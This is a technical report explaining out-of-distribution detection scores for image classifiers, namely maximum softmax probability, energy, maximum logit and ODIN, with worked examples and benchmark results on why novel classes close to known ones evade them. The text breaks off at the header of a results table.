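# Out-of-distribution scores for trained classifiers and why they miss novel classes close to the known ones

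## What a detector score is and how it is judged

An image classifier learns a fixed list of classes from labelled training images and assigns every image it receives to one of them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of noticing when an input belongs to none of these classes. Classes on the list are known, and all others are novel. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to a known class and comes from the same source as the training images.

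Most classifiers rest on what Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the closed-set assumption: test inputs follow the same distribution as the training data. Ordinary use breaks it easily. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, give the case of a model that recognises certain skin lesions and then, in a clinic, receives a picture of a different skin condition, or of no lesion at all. The model has only lesion names to choose from, so it returns one. (A neighbouring field, open-set recognition, studies nearly the same problem. Its tests usually split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, where OOD tests bring in a second dataset.)

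### From image to probabilities

A neural network classifier turns the pixels of an image into a feature vector, the list of activations in its penultimate layer. The last layer then computes one raw number per class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the features. *CORE* (2026), which proposes a detector, writes this step as ℓ = Wz, where z is the feature vector, ℓ is the list of logits, and W is a table of weights with one row per class. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit.

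Softmax then converts the logits f₁, …, fₙ of the n classes into probabilities:

probability of class i = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(fₙ))

Suppose a classifier is trained on cats, dogs and trucks, and computes logits of 4, 1 and 0 for a photograph. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 58.3, gives probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Suppose a photograph of an airplane then yields logits of 1, −2 and −3, each 3 lower than before. Every exponential shrinks by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the classifier also gives the airplane a 93.6% probability of being a cat.

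The formula also has no term for "none of these", so the probabilities of the known classes must add up to 1. With ten classes, the largest can never fall below 10%, and it is usually far higher because the exponential turns a small lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, found that only a small fraction of unfamiliar inputs get a low probability for every class. In their examples, a network labels a picture of rocks as a baseball and an unfamiliar fish as a hammerhead shark.

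So a confidence of 91% means little on its own. But detection only needs known inputs to generally get higher confidences than novel ones, even if those confidences are inaccurate, and Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that known inputs tend to score higher.

### Score and threshold

A detector consists of a score and a threshold. It computes the score, a single number, for each input and flags the input as novel or accepts it as known depending on which side of the threshold the score falls. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of some 40 methods, defines the detector as a function that returns 1 (novel) when the score is at least λ and 0 (known) otherwise. That score rises with novelty, whereas many others, such as the largest softmax probability, rise with familiarity. A minus sign converts one kind into the other. From here on, a high score means "probably known".

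The threshold can be set without novel data by scoring held-out inputs from the known classes and choosing the value that 95% of them meet or exceed.

A score is post-hoc if it is computed from a trained classifier without changing the classifier's weights. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *OpenOOD*, the first version of the same benchmark, that such a score can be added to an existing system and works with many architectures and training losses. Maximum softmax probability, ODIN, energy and Mahalanobis distance are all post-hoc. The first two use the softmax output, though ODIN also alters the image slightly beforehand. Energy uses the logits, and Mahalanobis distance uses the feature vector.

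Outlier exposure changes the network's weights, so it is not a post-hoc method. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) fine-tuned trained classifiers on the usual images together with a large collection of outliers, pushing the softmax output on the outliers towards equal probabilities for all classes. In their main experiments, the score is still the maximum softmax probability, computed from the fine-tuned network. Benchmarks rank outlier exposure beside the post-hoc scores, although it uses extra data.

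### Kinds of novelty, and the datasets that supply them

Semantic shift is a change in which classes appear, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives an airplane. Covariate shift is a change in how images of the same classes look: blur, another camera, a cartoon of a cat. The practical difference, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) put it in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, is that covariate shift preserves the label, while under semantic shift the classifier has no chance of giving a correct one. OOD detection in the sense used here is about semantic shift. (Some benchmarks add blurred or restyled images of known classes and count it as an error to flag them, which goes by the name of full-spectrum evaluation.)

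Test datasets often combine new classes with a new look. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) point to scene photographs from the Places dataset, which differ from ImageNet images in both ways. A detector that flags these photographs for an ImageNet classifier may be responding to either difference.

A novel class is called near-OOD if it resembles the known classes and far-OOD if it does not. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the objects in CIFAR-100 are near-OOD, while digits and surface textures are far-OOD. Benchmark designers sort whole datasets into these two groups, using resemblance for the small datasets and measured difficulty for ImageNet.

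Five datasets recur in the experiments, some of them as known data in one test and novel data in another:

- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in 10 classes, among them airplane, bird and truck, as Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*.
- CIFAR-100 has as many images of the same size, from the same parent collection, in 100 other classes. Some come very close: Hendrycks and colleagues note that CIFAR-10 has automobiles and trucks while CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks.
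- SVHN consists of 32×32 colour photographs of house numbers, with the ten digits as classes.
- Tiny ImageNet is a 200-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection at 64×64 pixels.
- ImageNet-1K has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and serves as the standard large-scale test.

### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random novel one. Take four known inputs with scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and three novel inputs with scores 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. That makes 12 pairs. The known inputs at 0.9 and 0.8 beat all three novel ones, the input at 0.6 beats two, and the input at 0.4 beats only the one at 0.3. Nine pairs out of 12 are in the right order, so the AUROC is 75%. A random score would get 50%. (A tie counts as half a pair, a convention that *Out-of-Distribution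 Detection on Graphs* (2025) builds into its formula.)

The name comes from a graph that gives the same number. The graph plots the share of known inputs accepted against the share of novel inputs accepted as the threshold is lowered. The detector accepts the first novel input at a threshold of 0.7, when it has already accepted half of the known inputs. It accepts the second at 0.5, after three quarters of the known inputs, and the third at 0.3, after all of them. The area under the curve is the average of these three shares, which is again 0.75.

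Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale for reading AUROC values, though they called it debatable. On this scale, above 90% is excellent, 80% to 90% is good, 70% to 80% is fair, and 60% to 70% is poor.

AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds, but anyone who deploys the detector has to choose one. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, not on the gaps between them. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated detectors with nearly the same AUROC, some with a wide gap between known and novel scores and some with hardly any. When the gap is small, a slightly misplaced threshold lets many novel inputs through or flags many known ones.

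FPR95 is the share of novel inputs accepted at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of known inputs. Lower is better. In the small example, accepting at least 95% of four known inputs means accepting all four, so the threshold drops to 0.4. The novel inputs at 0.7 and 0.5 are then accepted too, and FPR95 is 67%.

The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same detector. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran ODIN on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using one threshold for all the novel datasets. The AUROC was 99.1% on Tiny ImageNet, and 4.3% of the novel images passed as known. On SVHN the AUROC was 89.9%, just short of "excellent", but 51% of the images passed.

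FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, but papers differ on which class counts as positive. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), who introduced ODIN in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, count known inputs as positive, which leads to the definition just given. Hendrycks and colleagues count novel inputs as positive, so their threshold catches 95% of the novel inputs, and their FPR95 is the share of known inputs wrongly flagged as novel. In the small example, catching all three novel inputs takes a threshold just above 0.7, which also rejects the known inputs at 0.6 and 0.4, so FPR95 is 50% under this definition and 67% under the first. The AUROC is 75% either way, because swapping the labels and reversing the scores leaves the same pairs correctly ordered.

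Humblot-Renaux and colleagues pointed out the mismatch in 2023, and it persists. Even the two versions of OpenOOD differ, since Yang and colleagues call known inputs positive and Zhang and colleagues call novel inputs positive. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, calls novel inputs positive but fixes its threshold at 95% of known inputs. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) reports the share of novel inputs accepted, while *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) reports the share of normal inputs that trigger an alarm. FPR95 values from different papers should therefore not be compared until their definitions have been checked. In this report, FPR95 means the share of novel inputs accepted unless noted otherwise.

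### What a score means in use

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common novel inputs are, but their frequency matters a great deal to a person who has to act on the flags.

Suppose a detector with an FPR95 of 60% receives 1,000 inputs, 20 of them novel. It passes 12 of the novel inputs and flags the other 8. It also flags 5% of the 980 known inputs, which is 49. The reviewer receives 57 flagged inputs, of which only 8 (14%) are novel.

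*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, gives the general formula. Let p be the share of inputs that are novel, h the share of novel inputs flagged, and a the share of known inputs flagged. Then

share of flags that are right = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·a)

With p = 0.02, h = 0.4 and a = 0.05, this is 0.008 / 0.057, the same 14%. If half of the 1,000 inputs were novel, the same detector at the same threshold would flag 200 novel inputs and 25 known ones, and 89% of its flags would be right. The mix in a benchmark can be much closer to this even split. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used 45,000 known ImageNet images and 49,000 novel ones from a single near-OOD dataset.

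A better score has a limited effect here, mainly because the threshold still flags 5% of known inputs. Even with an FPR95 of 0%, the reviewer would get all 20 novel inputs along with the same 49 known ones, and 29% of the flags would be right. Where novel inputs are rare, a more lenient threshold, such as one that accepts 99% of known inputs, reduces false alarms but misses more novel inputs, unless the score separates the two groups very well.

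*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured the effect on three pools of data, using a different kind of detector. In the pool where the target made up 100% of the items, 100% of the flags were correct. Where it made up 82%, 91% were correct, and where it made up 10.5%, 18% were correct, close to the 17.7% that the formula above predicted. Using the average precision from the first two pools as an estimate for the third would have overestimated its precision more than fivefold.

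The detector may also flag more than the intended 5% of known inputs. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which treats rare novelty as the normal case in production monitoring, found that a threshold set on training data flagged 1.94 times the intended share of known inputs, because new inputs from the known classes differ slightly from those in the training set. At that rate, the reviewer in the example would see about 95 known inputs alongside the 8 novel ones.

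## Maximum softmax probability and the energy score

Maximum softmax probability and energy are post-hoc scores computed from the same logits. Maximum softmax probability depends only on the differences between the logits, while energy also depends on their overall level. When energy performs better, it is mostly because it uses this extra information.

### Maximum softmax probability

The score is the probability of the predicted class:

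MSP(x) = exp(f_max) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(fₙ))

where f_max is the largest of the n logits. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in 2016 as a baseline that they hoped later methods would beat. They used it for two jobs, spotting a classifier's mistakes on known inputs and spotting inputs from somewhere else. It separated right from wrong answers on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 93%, so a low score can mean a hard known image as easily as a novel one.

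For the second job they mixed CIFAR-10 test images with photographs from SUN, a collection of 397 kinds of scene, and the AUROC was 95%. With a CIFAR-100 classifier it was 91%. The classifier of handwritten digits that gave random noise an average confidence of 91% still had an AUROC of 90% on that noise. Printed characters from notMNIST were harder to detect, with an average confidence of 92% and an AUROC of 85%. Handwritten characters from many alphabets had an AUROC of 96%, although a person might think them closer to handwritten digits than the printed characters are. The AUROC depends on how close the inputs are in the network's representation, which need not match how close they seem to a person.

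Some of the text experiments came nearer to the hard case. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on 15 of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup posts and used the other five topics as novel classes. The posts all come from one source, so a detector gets little help from a change of style, and the AUROC was 75%. (The same kind of split worked much better on Reuters news stories, at 92% and 95%, so held-out topics are not always hard.)

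The weakest result came from a program trained to label each word of newspaper text as a noun, a verb and so on. The AUROC was 80% against words from tweets but only 61% against words from weblogs, whose style is closer to newspaper prose. The average confidence on weblog words was 93%. Hendrycks and Gimpel marked the weblogs as atypically close to the training data. Blogs contain nouns and verbs just as newspapers do, so this is a change of style rather than class, but here too the probabilities differed less when the new material was closer to the old.

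In the same paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel improved on their baseline by attaching an extra module to the digit classifier. They trained the module to tell clean digits from blurred, rotated or noisy ones, using the network's internal features and its reconstruction of the image. AUROC rose from 93% to 100% on average over five novel datasets, and from 87% to 100% on notMNIST. The network therefore contained information about novelty that was partly lost in the maximum probability.

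### Energy and its link to softmax

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, went back one step, to the logits before softmax normalises them. They define the energy of an input as

E(x) = −T · log( exp(f₁/T) + … + exp(fₙ/T) )

The number T is called the temperature. Its recommended value is 1, which drops out of the formula. The name "energy" comes from physics, where the same expression gives the free energy of a system. Known inputs tend to have low energy, so the detector uses the negative energy, −E(x), as its score.

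A three-class classifier might give one input the logits (10, 2, 1) and another the logits (5, −3, −4). The second set is the first with 5 subtracted from every logit, so both inputs have a maximum softmax probability of 0.9995. Their negative energies are about 10.0 and 5.0, so of these two scores, only energy can separate the inputs with a threshold.

One line of algebra connects the two scores. At T = 1,

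log MSP(x) = f_max − log( exp(f₁) + … + exp(fₙ) ) = f_max + E(x)

For the first input this is 10 − 10.0005 and for the second 5 − 5.0005. Both come to −0.0005, the logarithm of 0.9995. Liu and colleagues use this identity to explain the weakness of the softmax score. Known inputs tend to have a high maximum logit and a low energy, and these signals cancel when added.

"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" illustrates the cancellation with two real images. A CIFAR-10 classifier assigned a maximum softmax probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 test image and 0.99 to an image of a house number from SVHN. Their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11, respectively.

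### The original energy results

Liu and colleagues used a WideResNet, a common type of convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. Their novel images came from one dataset of textures, one of house numbers and four of scenes. The table gives results for four of these datasets and the average over all six, in percent.

| Novel images | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, energy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy |
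|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 30.8 | 8.3 | 95.7 | 98.4 |
| Places365 scenes | 59.5 | 40.1 | 88.2 | 89.9 |
| SVHN house numbers | 48.5 | 35.6 | 91.9 | 91.0 |
| Textures | 59.3 | 52.8 | 88.5 | 85.2 |
| Average of six | 51.0 | 33.0 | 90.9 | 91.9 |

How much better the energy score looks than softmax depends a good deal on the measure. The paper's headline result is an 18-point drop in average FPR95, but average AUROC moved by only one point, and AUROC fell on house numbers and textures. On those two datasets, energy let fewer novel images through at the 95% threshold, but it must have done worse than softmax at some other thresholds.

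Both scores were much weaker with CIFAR-100 as the known data than with SVHN. With CIFAR-100, replacing maximum softmax probability with the energy score lowered FPR95 from 80.4% to 73.6% and raised AUROC from 75.5% to 79.6%. With SVHN, it lowered FPR95 from 22.5% to 13.8%.

None of the six datasets is near-OOD for CIFAR-10. The paper's one near test is in a separate comparison with generative models, which uses CIFAR-100 for the novel images. Energy's AUROC was 87% on that test, below its average of 91.9% on the six far datasets. The comparison doesn't include a softmax result for the same network, so we can't tell from it whether energy improved on softmax for the near classes.

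Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the network on a large set of outlier images, penalizing known images whose energy was too high and outliers whose energy was too low. This cut the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure.

### Does energy measure density?

There is also a theoretical argument for the energy score. A detector with access to the probability density of the training images, p(x), could flag any input with a low density, but an ordinary classifier learns only the probability of each class given the image.

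Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed how to get a density out of the logits all the same. They treat exp(f_y(x)), divided by a constant Z, as the joint probability of image x and class y. Summing over the classes gives

p(x) = ( exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(fₙ(x)) ) / Z, and so log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z

Because Z is the same for every image, ranking images by negative energy is the same as ranking them by density, provided the logits describe the joint probability.

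Liu and colleagues add an argument about why ordinary training should push the logits that way. For a training image of class y, the usual cross-entropy loss is

loss = −f_y + log( exp(f₁) + … + exp(fₙ) )

Each training step lowers the cross-entropy loss by raising the correct logit in proportion to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the classifier already gives to the correct class, and lowering every other logit in proportion to its class's probability. Once the classifier has learned an image, the correct logit dominates the sum inside the logarithm in the energy score, so these steps should raise the negative energy of training images overall, but they are not applied to novel images.

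The energy score adds the overall level of the logits to the information in softmax, but the cross-entropy loss does not fix that level. Adding 100 to every logit of an image lowers the first term of the loss by 100 and raises the second by 100, so the loss stays the same. The added amount can be any function c(x) of the image. The logits fᵢ(x) + c(x) give the same class probabilities, predictions and loss as fᵢ(x), but the negative energy changes by c(x). Two classifiers with identical training loss could therefore rank the same images in opposite orders by energy.

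Grathwohl and colleagues acknowledged this freedom and used it deliberately, training the network with an additional term that raises the density of real images relative to images sampled from the model. Liu and colleagues apply the density interpretation to networks trained without this term, and call the scores provably aligned with density, which is too strong. Yixuan Li, who co-wrote the energy paper, later reached a similar conclusion. In *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, Burapacheep and Li (2024) write that energy from unconstrained logits "does not necessarily reflect the log-likelihood".

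To remove the freedom, they train the network with feature vectors and class weight vectors of length 1, and assume that each class forms a cluster of a particular shape around its weight vector. If the classes are equally common, the log-sum-exp of the logits then equals the log density of the feature vector up to a scaling and a constant. Compared with ordinary energy on ImageNet, this lowered the average FPR95 on far-OOD data from 38.4% to 15.3%, and the FPR95 on a near-OOD dataset from 60.6% to 48.2%. However, the training changed along with the score, so the gain is not clean evidence for the density argument. The density is also that of feature vectors, not images, and it depends on the assumed cluster shape.

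A result in Grathwohl and colleagues' own paper casts doubt on whether density is the right target. They scored images with a network trained on CIFAR-10 to model density as well as classes. With CIFAR-100 as the novel data, the AUROC was 67% for the network's density and 87% for its maximum softmax probability. With SVHN, the figures were 67% and 89%. Glow, a purely generative model also trained on CIFAR-10, had an AUROC of 5% on SVHN because it nearly always assigned higher density to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs.

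The energy score may often work simply because it reflects the length of the feature vector. Logits are weighted sums of features, so an image that activates the features only weakly will get small logits for every class. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, note earlier findings that novel images tend to have shorter feature vectors than known ones, and that softmax normalises much of this information away. Trained networks tend to show this pattern, but the loss does not guarantee it for a given network or novel class.

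The energy score can also fail in the other direction, by giving unfamiliar inputs a high score. Liu and colleagues motivate their work with a theoretical result that networks built from ReLU units (which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero) can produce arbitrarily high softmax confidence far from the training data. But if we ignore constant terms, doubling a feature vector doubles the largest logit as well as the gaps between logits, so an input that gets high softmax confidence this way also has a high negative energy.

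*TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes have systematically larger logits than others, whatever the evidence in a particular image, and that the energy score mixes this offset with evidence about the input. It proposes estimating each class's average logit on known images and subtracting it before computing the energy.

### The maximum logit

In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) used f_max by itself, a simpler score that keeps the level of the logits without any exponentials. They chose it because a classifier trained on a large set of classes, such as ImageNet's, may split its probability among many that look alike. The maximum probability then drops for a familiar image just because its exact class is hard to pick.

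Three lines show how the scores are related. Let R = log(1 + the sum of exp(fᵢ − f_max) over all classes except the top one). Then, at T = 1,

log MSP = −R

maximum logit = f_max

negative energy = f_max + R

R measures how close the other classes come to the leader. It is near 0 when one class is far ahead, and it reaches log n when all n classes tie, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. The three scores thus treat competition between classes differently. Softmax penalises it, the maximum logit ignores it, and energy slightly rewards it. A third input, with two classes tied at the top, makes this visible:

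| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 1 | 0.9995 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 5, −3, −4 | 0.9995 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 10, 10, 1 | 0.5000 | 10 | 10.7 |

If the second input is novel and the third is a known image that falls between two similar classes, maximum softmax probability ranks them in the wrong order, and the other two scores rank them correctly.

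When one class leads clearly, the maximum logit and energy are nearly equal. Karunanayake, Seneviratne and Chawla (2023), in *ExCeL*, describe energy as a smooth approximation of the maximum logit. For a classifier without constant terms and with a single, positive top logit, *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that the top logit's share of the energy score never falls as the feature vector grows longer, and that it approaches 100%.

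As the temperature T approaches 0, negative energy approaches the maximum logit. For very large T, it approaches the average logit plus a constant, and the average is a poor score. When Liu and colleagues raised T from 1 to 1,000, FPR95 got worse. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues tested the plain average on classifiers that can give an image several labels. On two datasets, its AUROCs were 48% and 56%, about chance, while the maximum logit's were 91% and 90%.

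Their main comparison used a ResNet-50 trained on either ImageNet or Places365, a set of 365 kinds of scene. For the ImageNet classifier, the maximum logit raised the AUROC from 80% to 87% on textures and from 79% to 83% on scenes, but lowered it from 89% to 79% on one kind of random noise. For the scene classifier, it raised the AUROC from 72% to 98% on computer-generated blobs. The extra information in the logits helped the scene classifier least on Places69, which contains other kinds of scene and is the test set most like the known classes. There the AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%.

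On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct, the maximum logit gained just 0.14 points on average, which fits the explanation about similar classes. However, Vaze and colleagues found a larger effect on small datasets. They trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes, treated the other four as novel, and got an AUROC of 90.1% with softmax and 93.6% with the maximum logit. On Tiny ImageNet, where they trained on 20 classes, the AUROC was 82.7% with softmax and 83.0% with the maximum logit.

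None of the three formulas is best for every network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared them on several and found that softmax did best on a ResNet-50d, energy on a MobileNetV3 and the maximum logit on a Swin Transformer. Whether competition between classes should count for or against an input seems to depend on how the network spreads its logits.

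### Near novel classes that defeat both

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is given an image of a pickup truck from CIFAR-100 and produces high logits for both automobile and truck, as in the third row of the table. The maximum softmax probability is 0.5, which may be low enough to flag the image, but the energy score and maximum logit both indicate a highly familiar input. Now suppose another pickup image produces the same logits as a real truck, as in the first row. All three scores will then be the same for both images, as will any other score computed from the logits alone.

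Maximum softmax probability and the energy score both miss a near-OOD input when the classifier gives it a large logit for one known class and small logits for the others. The gap between the logits makes the maximum softmax probability high, and the size of the largest logit gives the input an energy score typical of the known classes.

Real cases may be slightly easier, because the remaining logits can differ. The energy score and maximum softmax probability depend on those logits only through a sum, so neither is affected by which class comes second. Karunanayake and colleagues found that the order of the classes after the top one is more predictable for known images than for novel ones. For example, when a CIFAR-100 classifier predicts "elephant" or "camel" for a known image, "bear" is likely to be among the next few classes. Their detector adds a score for this order to the maximum logit.

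A novel object can produce a high logit for a known class because the logit is a weighted sum of features, and the object may share the features that class uses. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argue that scores of this kind detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. *COSTARR* (2025) ties this to the last layer, where weights near zero suppress the features that a class does not use. If a novel bird has the bill and breast colour of a known species, these features raise that species' logit. An unfamiliar crest may activate other features, but if their weights are close to zero, the logit hardly changes. The maximum probability and the energy are then both high.

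*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the result the "familiarity trap", in which classifiers tend to confuse novel categories with very similar training categories at high confidence. Such images are fairly easy to find. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) removed the ImageNet-1K classes from a larger version of ImageNet, ran the remaining images through a ResNet-50 and kept those that the network classified with high confidence. Manual selection then reduced these to 2,000 images, released as ImageNet-O. Because the images were chosen for high confidence, softmax is guaranteed to do badly on them, and the dataset can't be used to estimate how common such images are.

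Comparisons that sort novel classes by their similarity to the known ones are more useful for measuring the effect of closeness. Vaze and colleagues trained a classifier on 100 bird species and divided the remaining species by how many visual attributes, such as bill shape, they shared with the known ones. The AUROC of the maximum logit was 88.3% on the dissimilar species and 79.3% on the similar ones. For aircraft models, it was 90.7% and 82.3%. The known and novel images come from the same collections, so a change of camera or style is unlikely to have caused the drop.

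Energy's lead over softmax also shrinks or disappears on novel classes close to the known ones. Burapacheep and Li tested both scores with an ImageNet classifier. On far-OOD data, the average AUROC was 89.9% for energy and 85.3% for softmax. On NINCO, their near-OOD dataset, the AUROCs were nearly equal (79.7% for energy and 80.0% for softmax), and energy had the worse FPR95 (60.6% against 56.9%). *GHOST* (2025) reports a small reversal with another network, DenseNet-121. On ImageNet categories far from the known ones, energy and the maximum logit both had an AUROC of 79%, and softmax had 77%. On categories close to the known ones, energy had 69%, the maximum logit 70% and softmax 71%.

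The pickup example suggests one possible reason. Some near-OOD images fall between two known classes, and maximum softmax probability is the only one of the three scores that penalises a tie between classes. This helps it detect those images, but it also causes false alarms on known images whose classes are hard to tell apart, and it doesn't help with a novel image that resembles only one class.

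## ODIN, which rescales the softmax and perturbs the input

ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks", makes two changes to maximum softmax probability. It divides the logits by a large number before the softmax, and it shifts every pixel of the image slightly in the direction that makes the network more confident. The shift adds information that the original logits lack, because even if a known truck and a pickup truck have identical logits, shifting their pixels may change the network's confidence by different amounts.

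### The procedure

Liang and colleagues compute the score in four steps.

1. Run the image x through the network and compute the top softmax probability at temperature T: S(x; T) = exp(f_max/T) / (exp(f₁/T) + … + exp(fₙ/T)).
2. Compute the gradient of log S with respect to the pixels, which gives the slope of log S for each pixel value. Keep only the sign of each slope and move each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises S: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x; T)).
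3. Run the altered image x̃ through the network and compute S(x̃; T).
4. Accept the input as known if S(x̃; T) is above the threshold.

The second step adapts a technique from work on adversarial examples, where a small change of this kind lowers the probability of the correct class and makes the network err. ODIN instead changes the image to raise the probability of whichever class the network has predicted, so it needs no label. The classifier still predicts from the original image, so its accuracy stays the same. The step requires a second run through the network and one gradient computation per image.

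### What a large temperature does

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(f_max/T) leaves only the gaps between the top logit and the others:

S = 1 / (sum over all classes of exp(−(f_max − fᵢ)/T))

When T is large, each exponent is small, and exp(−a) is close to 1 − a + a²/2. Substituting this gives the paper's expansion, here written with averages:

S ≈ 1 / ( n − (n − 1)·U₁/T + (n − 1)·U₂/(2T²) )

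U₁ is the average gap between the top logit and the other n − 1 logits, and U₂ is the average squared gap. As T grows, the U₂ term shrinks faster than the U₁ term, so for very large T the score ranks inputs by U₁ alone. Liang and colleagues prove that, without the pixel shift, the detection error approaches a constant as T grows. In their experiments, raising T beyond about 100 made little difference.

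Liang and colleagues found that U₁ tends to be larger for known images and that, among images with the same U₁, the known ones tend to have a larger U₂. A larger U₂ lowers the score, but a high temperature removes this penalty. They give the example of a photograph of a dog, which also gets a high logit for "cat" but low ones for "car" and "truck". Known classes often resemble other known classes in this way, so their gaps are uneven, and squaring inflates the large gaps, which raises U₂.

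Suppose an image of a known dog has logits of 10 for dog, 9 for cat and 0 for truck, and a novel image has logits of 5, 1 and 1. The largest logit exceeds the other two by an average of 5.5 for the dog and 4 for the novel image.

| Temperature | Score of the known dog | Score of the novel image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.965 |
| 10 | 0.440 | 0.427 |
| 1,000 | 0.3346 | 0.3342 |

Ordinary softmax ranks the novel image above the dog because the dog's probability is split with "cat". At T = 10, the dog already ranks higher. At T = 1,000, both scores are very close to 1/3, but a threshold can still separate them. Salehi and colleagues note that such scores may no longer be meaningful as confidences. Calibration also rescales logits, but it aims to make probabilities match observed accuracy and uses temperatures much closer to 1.

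Even at a high temperature, U₁ depends only on the gaps between the logits, so it does not reflect their overall level, which the energy score uses.

It also removes most of softmax's penalty for ties, which could matter for novel classes close to the known ones. Suppose there are ten classes, and one image has a logit of 10 for truck and 1 for every other class, while an image of a pickup truck has 10 for both truck and automobile and 1 for the rest. The maximum softmax probability is 0.999 for the first image and 0.500 for the second. U₁ only falls from 9 to 8, and ordinary variation in the top logit could easily hide that difference.

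Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the average gap directly as a score, without a softmax. They found that the least likely classes mostly add noise, so their main versions average over only the highest logits, which also gives a close runner-up more weight.

### Why the perturbation should lift known inputs more

If ε is small, the effect of the shift is nearly linear. Each pixel moves by ε in its favourable direction, so it adds ε times the size of its slope:

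log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε · G

where G is the sum of the absolute slopes over all pixels. Suppose a known and a novel image both have a top probability of 0.905, whose logarithm is −0.10, and G is 50 for the known image and 20 for the novel one. With ε = 0.001, the logarithms rise to −0.05 and −0.08, and the probabilities to 0.951 and 0.923. Two images that no threshold could separate are now apart.

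The argument works only if G is larger for known images than for novel ones. Liang and colleagues found that it was for a CIFAR-10 classifier and most of their novel datasets, even among images with equal softmax scores. They connect this to the finding that small perturbations can greatly change the softmax scores of known images. But the result comes from particular networks and datasets, and the usual training loss does not guarantee it for a new class.

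The temperature also affects how much the shift changes the score. The slope of log S is a weighted sum of the slopes of the gaps, where each weight is the probability of the corresponding other class divided by T. At T = 1, an image with a confidence near 100% has almost no probability left for the other classes, so its slopes are close to zero and the shift barely changes its score. At a high temperature, all classes have nearly equal weight. ODIN then ranks images approximately by U₁ plus ε times the summed absolute slopes of U₁, so the shift can fully raise the score of a confident known image. If ε is too large, the linear approximation becomes inaccurate, and Liang and colleagues saw detection get worse.

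The perturbation has had mixed results in later experiments. Salehi and colleagues write that temperature generally improves the separation more than the perturbation does. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, found that the perturbation did not improve results further on ImageNet, so they ran ODIN with ε = 0. (Li also co-invented ODIN.) In *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), the perturbation helped when the novel images were SVHN house numbers but worsened detection on LSUN scenes, Tiny ImageNet and STL-10, a set of object photographs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) added the same perturbation to a different score for an ImageNet classifier, and any amount of it worsened detection on three of four novel datasets. Known images apparently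 don't respond more strongly than novel ones in every pairing of datasets.

### The original results

Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on Wide ResNets and on DenseNets, another type of convolutional network. They made two versions of the Tiny ImageNet test images, one by cropping each image to a random patch of 32×32 pixels and one by shrinking the whole image to that size. The table gives some of their results, in percent.

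| Known data | Tiny ImageNet version | Network | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, ODIN | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
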